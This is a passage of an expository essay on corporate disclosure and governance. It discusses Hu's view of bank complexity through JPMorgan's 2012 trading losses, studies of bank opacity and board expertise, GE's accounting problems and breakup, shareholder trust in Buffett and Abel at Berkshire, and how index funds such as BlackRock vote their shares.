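Schwarcz thought that a determined team could decipher Enron's deals. Hu, who had run the SEC's division for risk and financial innovation, doubted that a bank could always describe itself, even if it wanted to. He argued this in *Too Complex to Depict?* (2012) and summarised the argument in *Innovation, “Pure Information,” and the SEC Disclosure Paradigm*. In his account, securities law makes the company an intermediary between investors and reality. The company observes and analyses its own business and writes a description, and investors see only that description.

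One obstacle is that companies describe themselves in words, accounting terms, charts and risk figures, which Hu thinks are all inadequate for modern finance. In a simple interest-rate swap, for example, a bank agrees to pay a rate that moves with the market and receive a fixed one. Its future payments depend on every later change in rates, so the bank needs a model even to estimate how much it might lose. A large bank holds huge numbers of these contracts, along with loans and currency trades, and must also estimate how they will all move together. Accounts are little help because they mostly record the past.

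Sometimes it is unclear which reality the company should describe. In an interview with the University of Texas School of Law, Hu gave the example of bonds backed by a pool of loans. A contract sets the order in which investors get their money, but a computer program divides it up, and the two may differ.

The other obstacle is that the company may not understand what it is describing. Hu calls a misunderstanding "true" when nobody in the company grasps the risk, and "functional" when somebody does but the company behaves as though nobody did. He found both at JPMorgan. The traders and their managers misunderstood the strategy. In April 2012, the office also gave senior management an optimistic forecast of possible losses that the person who calculated it did not trust. His supervisor had apparently chosen the method because it gave more favorable numbers.

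JPMorgan's case supports the argument that banks misunderstand their own positions better than the argument that they lack the tools to describe them. Hu wrote his first analysis in May 2012, when little was public, and assumed that nobody had misbehaved. The tapes later showed that some people had. The most misleading number investors received was the value-at-risk (VaR) figure. The bank could have corrected it in one plain English sentence, saying that it had changed its model and that the old one would have given a figure about twice as high. It is less clear whether any description could have told shareholders how much the portfolio would lose if the market turned, since the traders themselves did not know.

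### Raw data, common models and simpler banks

Hu's most distinctive remedy is for companies to let investors see the data for themselves. He compares this to sending someone a photograph of Mount Everest instead of a written description. The photograph has distortions too, but a viewer who knows the camera can allow for them. A bank could publish files of its positions for investors to analyse with their own models. The bank's misunderstandings would then no longer affect what investors saw.

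In JPMorgan's case this might have worked, up to a point. The portfolio contained a little over 100 different instruments, so a list would have taken up a few pages, and a specialist who read it in March could have seen that the hedge had become a bet. But rival traders would have read it too. JPMorgan was already struggling to get out of its positions because they were so large, and rivals who knew exactly what it had to sell could have made it pay more to do so. Hu accepts that banks will need to keep much of their data confidential.

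He also accepts that raw data shifts the analysis from the bank, which has the experts and a legal duty, to investors, who often have neither the skill nor a good enough reason to do it. Independent firms could do the analysis and sell the results, but only if somebody finds the study worth its cost, which is the difficulty Grossman and Stiglitz identified. The OCC's experience is not encouraging either, even though it received the breach reports free and was paid to read them.

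As a compromise, Hu proposes that regulators write one set of risk models, publish them, and make every bank apply them to its own holdings. Investors could then compare banks directly, and a bank could not halve its reported risk by changing its model. He suggests building on the Federal Reserve's tests of how banks would fare in a severe recession. However, the models might be bad, and every bank would still have to use them. Publishing them would also let traders see which risks the models miss. An analyst in JPMorgan's investment office tried to sort its trades into whatever categories would produce the lowest official total, and he would presumably have studied a public model for ways to do the same.

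The remaining option is to make the reality simpler. If a bank is too complex to describe, Hu argues, people should at least ask whether it is too complex to exist. He takes no position on breaking up the largest banks, because the costs would be very large. Smaller steps include standard contracts and the Volcker rule, an American ban on banks trading for their own profit that still lets them hedge. Enforcing that rule requires telling a hedge from a bet. Braunstein told investors that he expected the rule to permit the portfolio, though the bank had earlier warned regulators that it might prohibit such trading. OCC staff said that a draft of the rule would have allowed the trades, but the agency later withdrew that opinion. A cap on the portfolio's size would have been easier to enforce. JPMorgan's investment bank limited its positions in the same instruments, but the investment office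 had no such cap.

Honest disclosure may also conflict with a bank's safety. Hu explains in *Complex Risks, Disclosure Universes, and Modes of Information* (2014) that since 2013 large American banks have had to publish information under two systems. The SEC's rules are for investors, while the bank regulators' rules are meant to keep the banks and the financial system sound. A frank report of heavy losses helps investors decide whether to own the shares, but it may also frighten depositors into withdrawing their money.

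### Testing whether banks are unusually opaque

Some professional investors agree with Hu. He cites the hedge-fund manager Paul Singer, who reportedly said that even with 110 investment professionals he could not understand the financial condition of any large bank. But professional investors complain about many companies. Economists have looked for evidence that banks are harder to judge than other firms.

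Donald Morgan's *Rating Banks* (2002) uses disagreements between the two main credit-rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, to measure how hard companies are to judge from outside. The agencies should usually agree about a company that is easy to judge. Morgan compared their ratings of the same new bonds, issued by American companies between 1983 and 1993, and found that they disagreed more often about banks and insurers than about other firms. The disagreements were also more lopsided, with the same agency tending to give the lower grade. The agencies disagreed more about banks with more loans and trading assets, whose risks are hard to observe or easy to change, and about banks that relied more on borrowed money.

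Split ratings are an indirect sign that banks are hard to judge from outside. The agencies might understand banks equally well and still weigh the chance of a government rescue differently. They also judge only whether a bank will repay its bonds, and shareholders care about much more than that.

Mark Flannery, Simon Kwan and Mahendrarajan Nimalendran looked instead at share trading in *Market Evidence on the Opaqueness of Banking Firms' Assets* (2004). Dealers buy shares at one price and sell them at a slightly higher one. They widen the gap when they suspect that some customers know more than they do, because those customers will sell to them just before bad news and buy just before good news. A wide gap therefore suggests that some outsiders know more about a company than others. The study matched American banks with non-financial companies of similar size and compared how their shares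 traded in the 1990s. Large banks on the New York Stock Exchange traded much like their matches. Smaller banks on the Nasdaq market traded less often, but with similar gaps. From this and from analysts' profit forecasts, the three economists concluded that bank assets were not unusually opaque but "simply boring".

*The 2007–2009 Financial Crisis and Bank Opaqueness* (2013) revisited whether banks are more opaque than other companies, using data from 1990 to 2009 that included two crises. In normal times the evidence remained mixed. In the crises, the part of the trading cost that reflects fear of better-informed traders rose for banks relative to other companies. A bank's mix of assets affected how opaque it was, but the study could not identify particular kinds of asset that reliably mattered.

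A bank's opacity may matter little in an ordinary year. While borrowers are repaying their loans, investors lose little by knowing nothing about those loans, and few traders gain by investigating them. In a crisis, the same ignorance becomes expensive. That would reconcile Morgan's findings with those of Flannery and colleagues, since rating agencies are paid to consider what could go wrong even in good times. Trading data can also miss opacity, because the gap between buying and selling prices measures whether some people know more than others. If the whole market is equally ignorant, as it largely was about JPMorgan's portfolio in February 2012, the gap can stay narrow.

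### Judging the committee instead

JPMorgan's shareholders could not have valued the portfolio, but they knew which directors were responsible for overseeing the bank's risks. The board's Risk Policy Committee had included James Crown, who ran an investment firm; David Cote, the chief executive of the manufacturer Honeywell; and Ellen Futter, the president of the American Museum of Natural History. Hu thought some committee members' lack of a strong background in risk management had not helped.

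Before the annual meeting in May 2013, the two main firms that advise funds on voting, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, recommended withholding votes from all three directors, according to Governance Intelligence. CalPERS, the large Californian pension fund, withheld its votes "due to failures in risk oversight", the Los Angeles Times reported in *JPMorgan’s Jamie Dimon survives vote to strip him of chairman role*. The table shows the votes for each director as a percentage of those cast for or against. The 2013 figures come from the counts in JPMorgan Chase's *Annual Meeting Vote Results 2013*, and the 2012 figures from IR Magazine's *Three risk panel members win reappointment with bare majorities*.

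| Director | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Ellen Futter | 86% | 53.1% |
| James Crown | 97% | 57.4% |
| David Cote | 97% | 59.3% |

The other eight directors each won more than 91% of the vote, so shareholders had clearly singled out the committee. All three of its members kept their seats because each won a majority, but unopposed directors rarely do so badly. An observer quoted by the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2013) did not expect the board to keep anyone who fell below 60%. Futter and Cote left the board in July, and Crown stayed.

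Shareholders gave Dimon much more support, with about 98% of the vote. A proposal to split his two jobs, which the advisory firms supported, got 32%. The board had already halved his pay for 2012, to $11.5 million, but the bank had earned a record $21.3 billion that year and its share price had risen 32%. Judged by results, he looked like a successful manager who had made one expensive mistake. In East Idaho News' *JPMorgan Chase Shareholders Still Confident in CEO Jamie Dimon*, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar said many shareholders were upset about risk management but unsure whom to blame.

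The shareholders' vote may have been partly unfair. If managers kept the breaches from the committee, a derivatives expert in the museum president's seat would not have seen the reports either. But directors on a risk committee can insist on being told whenever the bank breaks a limit, and they don't need to understand credit derivatives to do so. Shareholders also voted a year after the loss. By then they could identify who had failed to oversee the trading, but in 2011 they could not have told from the committee's membership that the bank was about to lose billions.

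### Whether directors who understand finance help

The vote rested on the assumption that a better-qualified committee would have protected the owners. Harald Hau and Marcel Thum (2009) tested a similar assumption in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*. They collected the biographies of 593 members of the supervisory boards of Germany's 29 largest banks. These boards oversee the managers but do not run the company. Hau and Thum scored each board on its members' education and their experience of finance and management, then compared the scores with the banks' losses in the financial crisis. Banks whose boards had less financial competence tended to have larger losses, and the boards of state-owned banks were markedly less competent in finance than those of private banks.

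American evidence points the other way. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson (2014) studied the independent directors of American banks, who do not work for the bank. Before the crisis, banks with more financial experts among these directors took more risk, by both balance-sheet and share-price measures. Those banks performed slightly better before the crisis and a good deal worse during it.

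Both findings can be true, because someone can understand a risk and still want to take it. Suppose a bank has £100 million of assets, of which depositors supplied £95 million and shareholders £5 million. It can make a bet with an even chance of gaining £8 million or losing £12 million. On average the bet loses £2 million. But if it succeeds, the shareholders' stake grows to £13 million, and if it fails, they lose only their £5 million, while depositors or the state's deposit insurance bear the other £7 million. The bet therefore raises the average value of the shareholders' stake from £5 million to £6.5 million. A director who understands this and acts for the shareholders might approve the bet, while one who does not understand it might approve it by mistake or refuse it out of caution.

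On this reading, the weakest German boards let their banks buy assets whose risks they could not see, while some expert American directors saw the risks and thought them worth taking. The studies also cover different people. Adding someone who can read a balance sheet to a board with few such people may prevent blunders, while adding another banker to a board of bankers may mainly increase its appetite for risk. Neither study was an experiment. State ownership may have led German banks into losses regardless of their directors' backgrounds, and American banks that already planned to take more risk may have recruited experts to help them do so.

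Shareholders also differ in how much risk they want the experts to take. Someone with a small investment in one bank may welcome a director who accepts the bet above. A shareholder who holds the whole index also owns the companies that suffer when banks fail together, and so has reason to prefer a director who understands the bet and rejects it.

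## General Electric and Berkshire Hathaway: two ways to own a conglomerate

A conglomerate owns businesses in unrelated industries, which makes it harder for shareholders to oversee. Someone who can judge a jet engine may know nothing about nursing-home insurance, and the company's profit combines the results of both businesses. General Electric (GE), an American manufacturer founded in the nineteenth century, owned both and split into separate companies after its share price collapsed. Berkshire Hathaway, which the investor Warren Buffett ran for six decades, has not split up, and its shareholders have relied largely on their trust in him.

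### A finance company inside a manufacturer

GE's finance arm, GE Capital, made loans, leased out aircraft and held old insurance policies. GE published its accounts in separate columns for the whole group, the industrial businesses and GE Capital. The columns could mislead readers when the industrial businesses traded with GE Capital.

Suppose the ferry company sets up a finance arm. A school owes the ferry business £100,000 a year for the next five years, and the finance arm buys the right to this money for £450,000. The ferry column now shows £450,000 of cash, although the group has received nothing from outside. For the next five years, the ferry column will show no cash from the school.

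GE Power, which made and maintained gas turbines, did this on a large scale. Its maintenance contracts lasted 15 to 30 years, and GE recorded revenue from them in proportion to the work done, measured as the share of the estimated total cost it had already spent. In a hypothetical contract, a customer will pay $200 million and GE expects to spend $150 million. After spending $60 million, GE has done 40% of the work, so it records $80 million of revenue and $20 million of profit. It then cuts its estimate of the total cost to $120 million. The same $60 million now represents half the work, so revenue rises to $100 million and profit doubles to $40 million, even though GE has done no more work and no money has changed hands.

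The SEC's *In the Matter of General Electric Company* (2020) dealt with revisions of this kind. According to a summary of the order on the law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2020), lower cost estimates added more than $1.4 billion to GE Power's profit in 2016 (29% of the division's reported profit) and more than $1.1 billion in the first three quarters of 2017 (45%). According to the trade magazine POWER, GE would have missed its 2016 profit forecast without the lower estimates.

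Revenue that GE had recorded but not yet billed had reached about $5 billion, and managers told GE Power to raise earnings without letting this balance grow. The division sold claims on its customers' future payments, mostly to GE Capital, so that GE's industrial business could report the cash years early. According to Cooley PubCo, $878 million of this cash would otherwise have arrived in 2018, $585 million in 2019 and $807 million in later years. People inside GE called the practice a "drug" because the company had to keep doing it to get the same effect.

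Shareholders who compared GE's profit with its cash would have been reassured. This common test had also failed to expose the problems at Enron. Sales between two parts of GE should cancel out in the figures for the whole group, but the cash figure GE promoted covered only the industrial businesses, so it could include cash from sales to other parts of GE.

GE paid a $200 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. It noted that the SEC had neither alleged any misstatement in its past accounts nor required it to correct them. The lower cost estimates may have been reasonable, since GE Power was also cutting its actual costs. The SEC faulted GE for describing the profits without explaining where they came from (*General Electric Agrees to Pay $200 Million Penalty for Disclosure Violations*, 2020). As at JPMorgan, a sentence or two in each report could have supplied most of the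 missing information.

### Claims that arrive decades later

GE's other trouble came from long-term-care insurance policies that it had stopped taking on more than ten years earlier. These policies pay for nursing homes and help at home. GE reinsured them, which means it took over risks from the insurers that had sold them. GE's *Insurance Update* (2018) dates most of this business to between 1989 and 2006. GE sold much of its insurance operation in the mid-2000s but kept these policies, which it could not have sold without a large loss.

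Someone who buys such a policy at 60 may not claim until 85. To decide how much to set aside, the reinsurer must estimate how many policyholders will need care, for how long, and at what price. If it assumes that better medicine will reduce claims by just 1% a year, the claims it expects in twenty years fall by about 18%, and nobody can prove the assumption wrong for a long time. Judging managers by results works badly here, because those who made the estimate will probably have retired before the results arrive.

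The GE subsidiary that held the policies tested its reserves every year. In 2015, when claims came in higher than expected, its leaders avoided a loss by assuming more medical improvement in the future. In August 2016 the test showed a shortfall of $178 million. The subsidiary then switched to a method it called the "rollforward", which projected claims data from the end of 2015 forward nine months and ignored the claims that had arrived in 2016. This turned the shortfall into a surplus of $86 million. GE's internal auditors questioned the change, but Cooley PubCo reports that GE's executives did not hear of the method in 2016.

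In January 2018 GE announced a pre-tax charge of $9.5 billion and said that GE Capital would put about $15 billion into the insurance reserves over seven years (GE, 2018). The charge was more than fifty times the shortfall that the 2016 test had first shown, so even an honest report of that test would have shown shareholders only a small part of the problem. GE found the rest when it rebuilt its forecasts from scratch with outside actuaries, the specialists who estimate insurance claims. Its share price fell almost 75% over 2017 and 2018 as the problems in its power and insurance businesses came out.

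Some of the warning signs were public. By the 2010s, people in insurance knew that the whole industry had priced long-term-care policies too low. An investor could have used other insurers' losses to judge GE's policies, much as the ferry shareholders could use a rival line's takings to judge a bad January. But GE began publishing details of its exposure only in late 2017. Until then, the investor would have known that the policies were losing money, but not how much this mattered to GE.

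### Making the company simpler

GE replaced the managers of its power and insurance businesses and published more about both, which helped owners who were willing to study them. It then began to reduce how much owners had to study, as Hu had suggested for banks. In March 2021 GE (2021) agreed to combine its aircraft-leasing business, the main part of GE Capital still operating, with a competitor, AerCap. When the deal closed in November, Winoker (2021) told investors in *GE Announces Completion of GECAS-AerCap Combination* that GE would replace the three columns in its financial statements with one. Most of the internal trade that had confused readers disappeared along with the finance arm.

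Eight days later GE (2021) announced that it would split into three companies, for aircraft engines, healthcare and energy. It expected the separation to cost about $2 billion, plus up to $500 million in tax. Its reasons included giving each company a board with deep knowledge of its industry and shares that would appeal to more investors. The healthcare company separated in 2023 and the energy company, GE Vernova, on 2 April 2024. The remaining company became GE Aerospace (2024).

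Since General Electric split into three companies, an investor who understands engines can buy that business without also buying hospital scanners. An index fund still holds all three companies, but it now has a separate share price for each, set by people who follow that industry, and three boards to vote on. If the energy company is badly run, its share price will fall separately from the other two, and the fund can vote against its directors without punishing the people who make engines. The split gave passive owners better signals without requiring them to learn anything more about the businesses.

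GE's breakup left the parts that were hard to judge in place. The old insurance policies stayed with the engine maker, GE Aerospace. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for 2025, lists $23.8 billion of reserves for 201,700 long-term-care policies, whose holders are 80 years old on average. The company says its forecasts of their health use many inputs, some of them subjective. Its engine business also depends on maintenance contracts of 10 to 25 years, with expected billings of $174 billion. If GE Aerospace raised its estimate of the contracts' profitability by one percentage point, the balance for them would change by $400 million.

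GE Aerospace follows a rule that would have limited the revisions at GE Power. It includes a cost saving in its estimates only after the saving has appeared in actual results, or after regulators or engineers have approved the change that produces it. This rule applies oversight by constraint to an accounting estimate. A shareholder can understand it without knowing how to overhaul an engine, though only an auditor can check that the company follows it.

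By the middle of 2025 investors valued GE Aerospace at more than $270 billion, well above the value of the whole group when it announced the split. Airlines were recovering from the pandemic in those years and needed engines, so the increase is weak evidence that being simpler helped.

### Whether investors mark down conglomerates

Economists have studied the question across thousands of companies. In *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value* (1995), Philip Berger and Eli Ofek estimated what each division of a diversified company would be worth on its own, added up the estimates, and compared the total with the company's actual value. They took the typical ratio of value to sales, assets or profits among companies working only in the division's industry. Using sales, the measure is

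excess value = ln(V / Σ sᵢmᵢ),

where V is the company's actual value, sᵢ is the sales of division i, and mᵢ is the typical ratio of value to sales in its industry. Suppose the ferry company also owns hotels. The ferries sell £20 million of tickets a year and ferry companies are worth one times their sales, while the hotels take £10 million and hotel companies are worth twice theirs. The parts should be worth £40 million. If the company is worth £35 million, its excess value is ln(35/40), or about −0.13.

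That is close to the average Berger and Ofek found. Between 1986 and 1991, diversified American companies traded at 13% to 15% less than the sum of their parts. The gap was smaller when the divisions were in related industries. Berger and Ofek traced some of the gap to companies that invested too much in weak industries and used good divisions to support bad ones. They excluded companies with a financial division, so their average does not directly describe GE or Berkshire.

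José Manuel Campa and Simi Kedia questioned whether diversification caused the gap. A company may choose to diversify because its own industry is in decline, in which case its shares would have been cheap anyway. *Explaining the Diversification Discount* (2002) followed American companies from 1978 to 1996 and used three methods to allow for this choice. One method used facts about a company's industry, such as the share of sales made by diversified companies, to predict whether the company would diversify. The discount shrank under every method, and in some estimates it became a premium. That method works only if the industry facts affect a company's value through diversification alone, which is difficult to prove.

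Belén Villalonga reached a similar result in *Does Diversification Cause the "Diversification Discount"?* (2004) by comparing companies that had diversified with similar ones that had not. Her *Diversification Discount or Premium?*, published the same year, challenged the data. Berger and Ofek had used the divisions that companies reported, and managers have some freedom to decide what counts as a division. Villalonga used census records of individual workplaces to sort the same companies' activities into industries. She found a premium with the census records and a discount with the companies' own reports.

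So the average discount is weak evidence that breaking up a company makes it more valuable. It is also a poor measure of whether shareholders can understand a company, since they might understand a conglomerate perfectly and still dislike how it spends its money.

In *Complicated Firms* (2012), Lauren Cohen and Dong Lou tested more directly whether conglomerates are harder for investors to understand. They looked at news about a whole industry, which affects both companies that operate only in that industry and conglomerates that also operate in others. Investors can apply news about ferries to a ferry company at once, but if the company also owns hotels, they have to work out how much of its business the news affects. For each conglomerate, Cohen and Lou built a portfolio of single-industry companies, weighted by the share of the conglomerate's sales in each industry. Every month they ranked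 the conglomerates by their portfolios' returns the month before, bought the top tenth and sold the bottom tenth short.

This strategy would have earned no unusual return if prices had already reflected the news, but between 1977 and 2009 it earned about 1.18% a month, or roughly 14% a year, before trading costs. The effect was stronger for more complicated companies. Analysts were also slow to react, and changes in their forecasts for single-industry companies predicted later changes in their forecasts for conglomerates.

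The delay lasts weeks, so it hardly affects an index fund that holds its shares for decades. It matters more as a sign of how investors handle a complicated company, because they took a month to combine the information when everything they needed was already public. At GE, investors also didn't know the size of the insurance exposure, and the delay lasted years.

### What Berkshire's owners accept

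Berkshire Hathaway is at least as hard to analyze from its filings. It owns dozens of businesses, including the car insurer GEICO, the BNSF railway and See's Candies, and a large portfolio of shares in other companies. Its accounts combine many of the smaller businesses into broad groups. It has not paid a dividend since 1967, and it does not hold the quarterly calls at which most large companies answer analysts' questions.

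Buffett acknowledged these limits. In *An Owner's Manual*, a statement of principles first sent to shareholders in 1996, he warned that Berkshire's consolidated earnings "may reveal relatively little about our true economic performance". He promised to report the facts he would want if he and the shareholders changed places, but said he would discuss Berkshire's stock trades only as far as the law required.

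Shareholders can check whether Berkshire has followed some of its principles. One was to keep a dollar of profit only if this added at least a dollar to the company's market value over time. Buffett wrote that "noble intentions should be checked periodically against results", and anyone with the share price and the profit figures can make that check. Another was to borrow sparingly, which shareholders can check on the balance sheet. The promise of candour is harder to test, because a shareholder cannot see what a manager has left out.

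Buffett's own stake made the promise more believable. Nearly all of his wealth was in Berkshire shares, and he took a salary of $100,000 a year. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, his α was close to 1, because the decision that was best for him was usually best for the other owners too. At Enron, by contrast, Fastow gained when the company made a bad deal with his partnership.

Then there was the record. Berkshire's 2024 annual report gives an average gain of 19.9% a year in its share price since 1965, against 10.4% for the S&P 500 with dividends. A record this long is rare, and its length matters. If a manager beats the market by m percentage points a year on average, and the yearly gap typically swings by s points around that average, then it takes about

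(2s/m)²

years before luck becomes an unlikely explanation by the usual statistical standard. A good manager who gains 3 points a year, with swings of 15, would need a hundred years. Buffett's gap was about 9.5 points. With swings of 25 points, an assumed figure, he would have needed about 28 years, and he had sixty. Even so, investors noticed Buffett because he had done well, and among thousands of managers a few will have long lucky runs. Much of his lead also came from the early decades, when Berkshire was small.

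### From Buffett to Abel

Greg Abel, who had run Berkshire's energy business and then all its businesses outside insurance, became chief executive on 1 January 2026. Buffett remains chairman, as Entrepreneur's *‘A Very Hard Act to Follow’* reports. Berkshire's shares fell by about 5% on the first trading day after Buffett announced the change in May 2025. The fall roughly indicates what investors thought his presence was worth, although they had known for years that he would have to stop and had probably allowed for some of the loss.

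Berkshire's reporting and stated principles have changed little under Greg Abel. AP's *Warren Buffett's successor Greg Abel publishes his first letter to Berkshire Hathaway* reports that he and Buffett have both told investors not to expect significant changes in how the company operates. In his first letter to shareholders, in February 2026, Abel promised to keep Buffett's principles (Insurance Journal, *Berkshire Hathaway’s Abel Vows Firm Will Thrive Beyond Buffett*, 2026). The same day, Berkshire wrote down its stakes in Kraft Heinz and Occidental Petroleum by $4.5 billion (Funk, *Berkshire Hathaway shareholders just woke up to a letter by someone other*, 2026). Berkshire had bought both stakes under Buffett, so the loss reflects his judgement more than Abel's.

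The owners' reasons for trust have changed more. Abel owns far less of Berkshire than Buffett does, and as a vice-chairman he earned about $21 million in 2024, so he is closer to an ordinary well-paid executive. He has a good reputation for running businesses but a short record of deciding where the whole group's money should go. He was 63 when he wrote the letter, so by the formula above, even if he beat the market by 3 percentage points a year for the rest of his career, nobody could rule out luck.

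Buffett seems to have seen the difficulty, and in a letter of November 2025 he in effect used shareholders' trust in him to support Abel. He said he was giving away his fortune faster but would keep a significant number of shares until shareholders were as comfortable with Abel as they had been with him and his late partner, Charlie Munger.

Investors praised Abel at the annual meeting in May, the first that Buffett did not lead, according to Bloomberg's *Berkshire Investors Praise Greg Abel at Post-Buffett Meeting* (2026). But people who travel to Omaha for a shareholders' meeting probably like the company more than most owners do, and index funds hold Berkshire whether or not their managers trust Abel.

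### Where trust in a manager runs out

Shareholders who trust the person running a company can study it much less. Berkshire's owners did not need to know why Buffett had bought a railway, or what each of his factories earned, as long as they had good reason to think that he knew and that he would lose money with them if he was wrong. Trust also lets a manager make a purchase that looks foolish for several years.

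A good track record cannot replace correct figures, because it is made of figures. GE, like Berkshire, had a record that shareholders could admire. The SEC (2009) noted that GE met or beat analysts' profit forecasts in every quarter from 1995 until it filed its 2004 annual report, under two chief executives. The agency also alleged four accounting violations in 2002 and 2003, including recording more than $370 million of revenue from locomotives that GE had not yet sold. GE settled the case for $50 million without admitting or denying the charges. Only one of the violations turned a missed forecast into a met one, so most of the run may have been genuine. Still, real businesses have bad quarters, and a record without any should have made shareholders more curious. Berkshire's record includes years of heavy losses, and Buffett described his mistakes in his letters.

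Trusting the chief executive also does not protect owners from problems the chief executive has not heard about. GE's executives did not know about the rollforward, so an honest chief executive could have signed the same misleading reports. Berkshire is exposed to this too, because it leaves its subsidiaries' managers largely alone. Buffett had known and trusted David Sokol for more than a decade, and many people expected Sokol to succeed him. In 2011 Sokol resigned after it emerged that he had bought about $10 million of shares in the chemicals company Lubrizol before suggesting that Berkshire buy it. Berkshire's audit committee concluded that he had broken company rules. Sokol denied wrongdoing, and the SEC took no action against him.

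Shareholders who trust a manager can forgive bad investments, as Berkshire's have several times, but they are much less likely to forgive a lie. Buffett, quoted by Barchart, warned managers who fool their shareholders that "you will soon believe your own baloney". Shareholders who have studied a company can correct a manager's false statement and keep the rest of their analysis, while those who relied on his word have to doubt everything he has told them and have no analysis of their own to fall back on.

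## Index funds: voting at thousands of companies without studying each

Berkshire's shareholders could decide whether they trusted Buffett, but the manager of an index fund can't choose companies by whether it trusts the people running them. Somebody must still vote the shares. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street dominate the business, and Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, put the three firms' combined share of the votes at S&P 500 companies at about a fifth. Fund managers use the word "stewardship" for both this voting and their talks with companies.

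### How BlackRock decides a vote

In the year to June 2026, BlackRock's index stewardship team voted on 154,110 proposals at 12,296 companies, according to BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026). The team has a little over 60 people in nine offices. If they split the proposals equally, each would vote on about ten every working day. Vanguard voted on 190,710 proposals at 13,432 companies in 2025, according to *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (Morrison, 2026).

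BlackRock's stewardship team writes its policies in advance, according to its annual report on stewardship (BlackRock, 2026). They include voting guidelines for ten markets on matters such as how many directors should be independent of the managers and how many boards one person may sit on. An outside firm applies the guidelines to routine items and recommends a vote. It passes anything unusual or contentious to a BlackRock analyst, who can make an exception. Analysts can refer mergers, board contests and disputes over pay to more senior staff. BlackRock describes the vast majority of its decisions as straightforward applications of its policies.

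In effect, the guidelines screen for outliers. BlackRock votes with managers at companies with ordinary boards and ordinary pay, and looks more closely at unusual ones. It supported managers on about 88% of proposals. When it opposed directors, the most common reason was a lack of independence, cited at 1,819 companies. Pay came next, at 596, followed by the mix of people on the board and directors with too many other commitments. An analyst can check all of these without knowing whether the company's strategy is good.

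BlackRock also buys research from advisory firms such as Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, but says it does not follow their voting recommendations. In 2025 it sided with managers on about 77% of the shareholder proposals where Institutional Shareholder Services had advised voting against management. It does rely on outside advice when it has a conflict of interest. For example, Cisco's chief executive sits on BlackRock's board, so BlackRock left the voting recommendations for Cisco's 2025 meeting to an outside adviser.

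BlackRock's team also talks to companies, usually at the companies' request. In the year to June 2026 it met 2,018 companies, about one in six of those where it voted, and met 475 of them more than once. It concentrates on large holdings, so the companies it met made up about 70% of the value of its clients' shares. A separate team of 13 works with the BlackRock fund managers who pick shares and therefore study companies closely.

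### A contested election at Klabin

Klabin, a Brazilian paper and pulp manufacturer, has a controlling shareholder who would normally decide who sits on the board. Before the April 2026 annual meeting, two minority shareholders nominated candidates to compete with the controlling shareholder's list.

Brazilian rules gave them two ways to win seats. One was cumulative voting, in which each share carries one vote per seat and its owner can give all those votes to one candidate. If the ferry company elected five directors this way, an owner with just over a sixth of the shares could be sure of choosing one. The other was a separate election for additional directors, in which the controlling shareholder could not vote.

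BlackRock's staff compared the nominees' independence, skills and experience. They concluded that two people Klabin had classified as independent were less independent than the label suggested, for reasons such as links to the controlling shareholder or long service on the board. BlackRock then backed two of the minority shareholders' nominees, one in each type of vote, because they had experience of capital markets and of other public companies' boards. Both won, and the number of independent directors rose from two to four out of 14.

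Somebody had to check the company's own label to reach that decision, which a purely mechanical screen would not have done. But BlackRock's published reasons do not mention pulp prices, the condition of the mills or Klabin's debts. The same analyst could have judged a hospital chain's nominees in much the same way. BlackRock's vote helped put people on the board who could question the managers about pulp, without BlackRock needing to know what they should ask.

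Candidates' careers are less useful for deciding a contest over strategy. In May 2021 a little-known hedge fund, Engine No. 1, won three seats on the oil company Exxon's board with support from the three big index managers. According to Schwartz's *Stewardship Theater*, the new directors planned to push Exxon towards renewable energy. Whether this would benefit shareholders depended on future demand for oil, the cost of rival fuels and Exxon's ability to change its business. An investor could approve of every candidate's record without knowing whether the plan would work.

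### Three days a year for a billion dollars

Bebchuk and Hirst estimated how much attention the three managers could give each company. They used the number of stewardship staff in 2017 and assumed that each person worked 250 days a year, with no time taken for holidays, training or administration. BlackRock's 33 people therefore supplied 8,250 days, or 2.45 days for each $1 billion of the $3.36 trillion of shares that BlackRock managed. They also made a more generous estimate for American companies, assuming that these received 75% of the staff's time although they made up less than a quarter of the companies held.

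| | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewardship staff, 2017 | 33 | 21 | 11 |
| Shares managed | $3.36 trillion | $3.51 trillion | $1.84 trillion |
| Days per $1 billion held worldwide | 2.45 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Days per $1 billion held in American companies | 3.17 | 1.84 | 1.69 |
| Cost per $1 billion held in American companies | $3,805 | $2,213 | $2,025 |

Even the generous estimate leaves little time to read the hundreds of pages that Bebchuk and Hirst thought a proper review of one company would require. The estimate is an average, and a team may spend weeks on a contested merger and minutes on a routine meeting. It also understates the effect of the work, because one guideline decision can change votes at thousands of companies. Bebchuk and Hirst accept this, but think guidelines are no substitute for studying particular companies.

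The teams have grown since then. Schwartz reports that Vanguard had 35 people by the early 2020s, and they voted on 137,826 proposals in the first half of 2021, or more than thirty each per working day. BlackRock's index team is now nearly twice the size of its whole 2017 team, but BlackRock now manages $8.79 trillion in index shares. By Bebchuk and Hirst's method, 60 people could give each $1 billion about 1.7 days, less than in 2017. Part of the fall comes from rising share prices, which don't make a company harder to study.

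### Who would pay for more study

Bebchuk and Hirst argue that index fund managers have too little incentive to study the companies they vote on. Suppose a fund has $1 billion in a company, and studying the company would raise the value of that stake by 0.1%, or $1 million. The fund's investors would gain from any study costing less than $1 million. But a manager who charges a 0.5% fee would receive only $5,000 of the gain, and so has no reason to spend more than that. Many index funds charge much less than 0.5%.

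They also argue that fund managers have reasons to avoid offending the companies they invest in. Executives can lobby politicians to restrict the big funds' power. American disclosure rules also discourage confrontation. An investor that owns more than 5% of a company can usually file a short form if it is not trying to influence who controls the company. Otherwise it must file a longer one with details of its trades, which would be very costly for a fund that trades constantly.

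Bebchuk and Hirst's evidence fits this account. They read every example of a private conversation in the managers' stewardship reports and found none that began because a company had performed badly. None of the roughly 2,400 nominations investors made to American boards between 2008 and 2017 came from the big three. BlackRock now says most of its conversations cover strategy and financial resilience, but it also says it does not direct strategy, and it still does not nominate directors.

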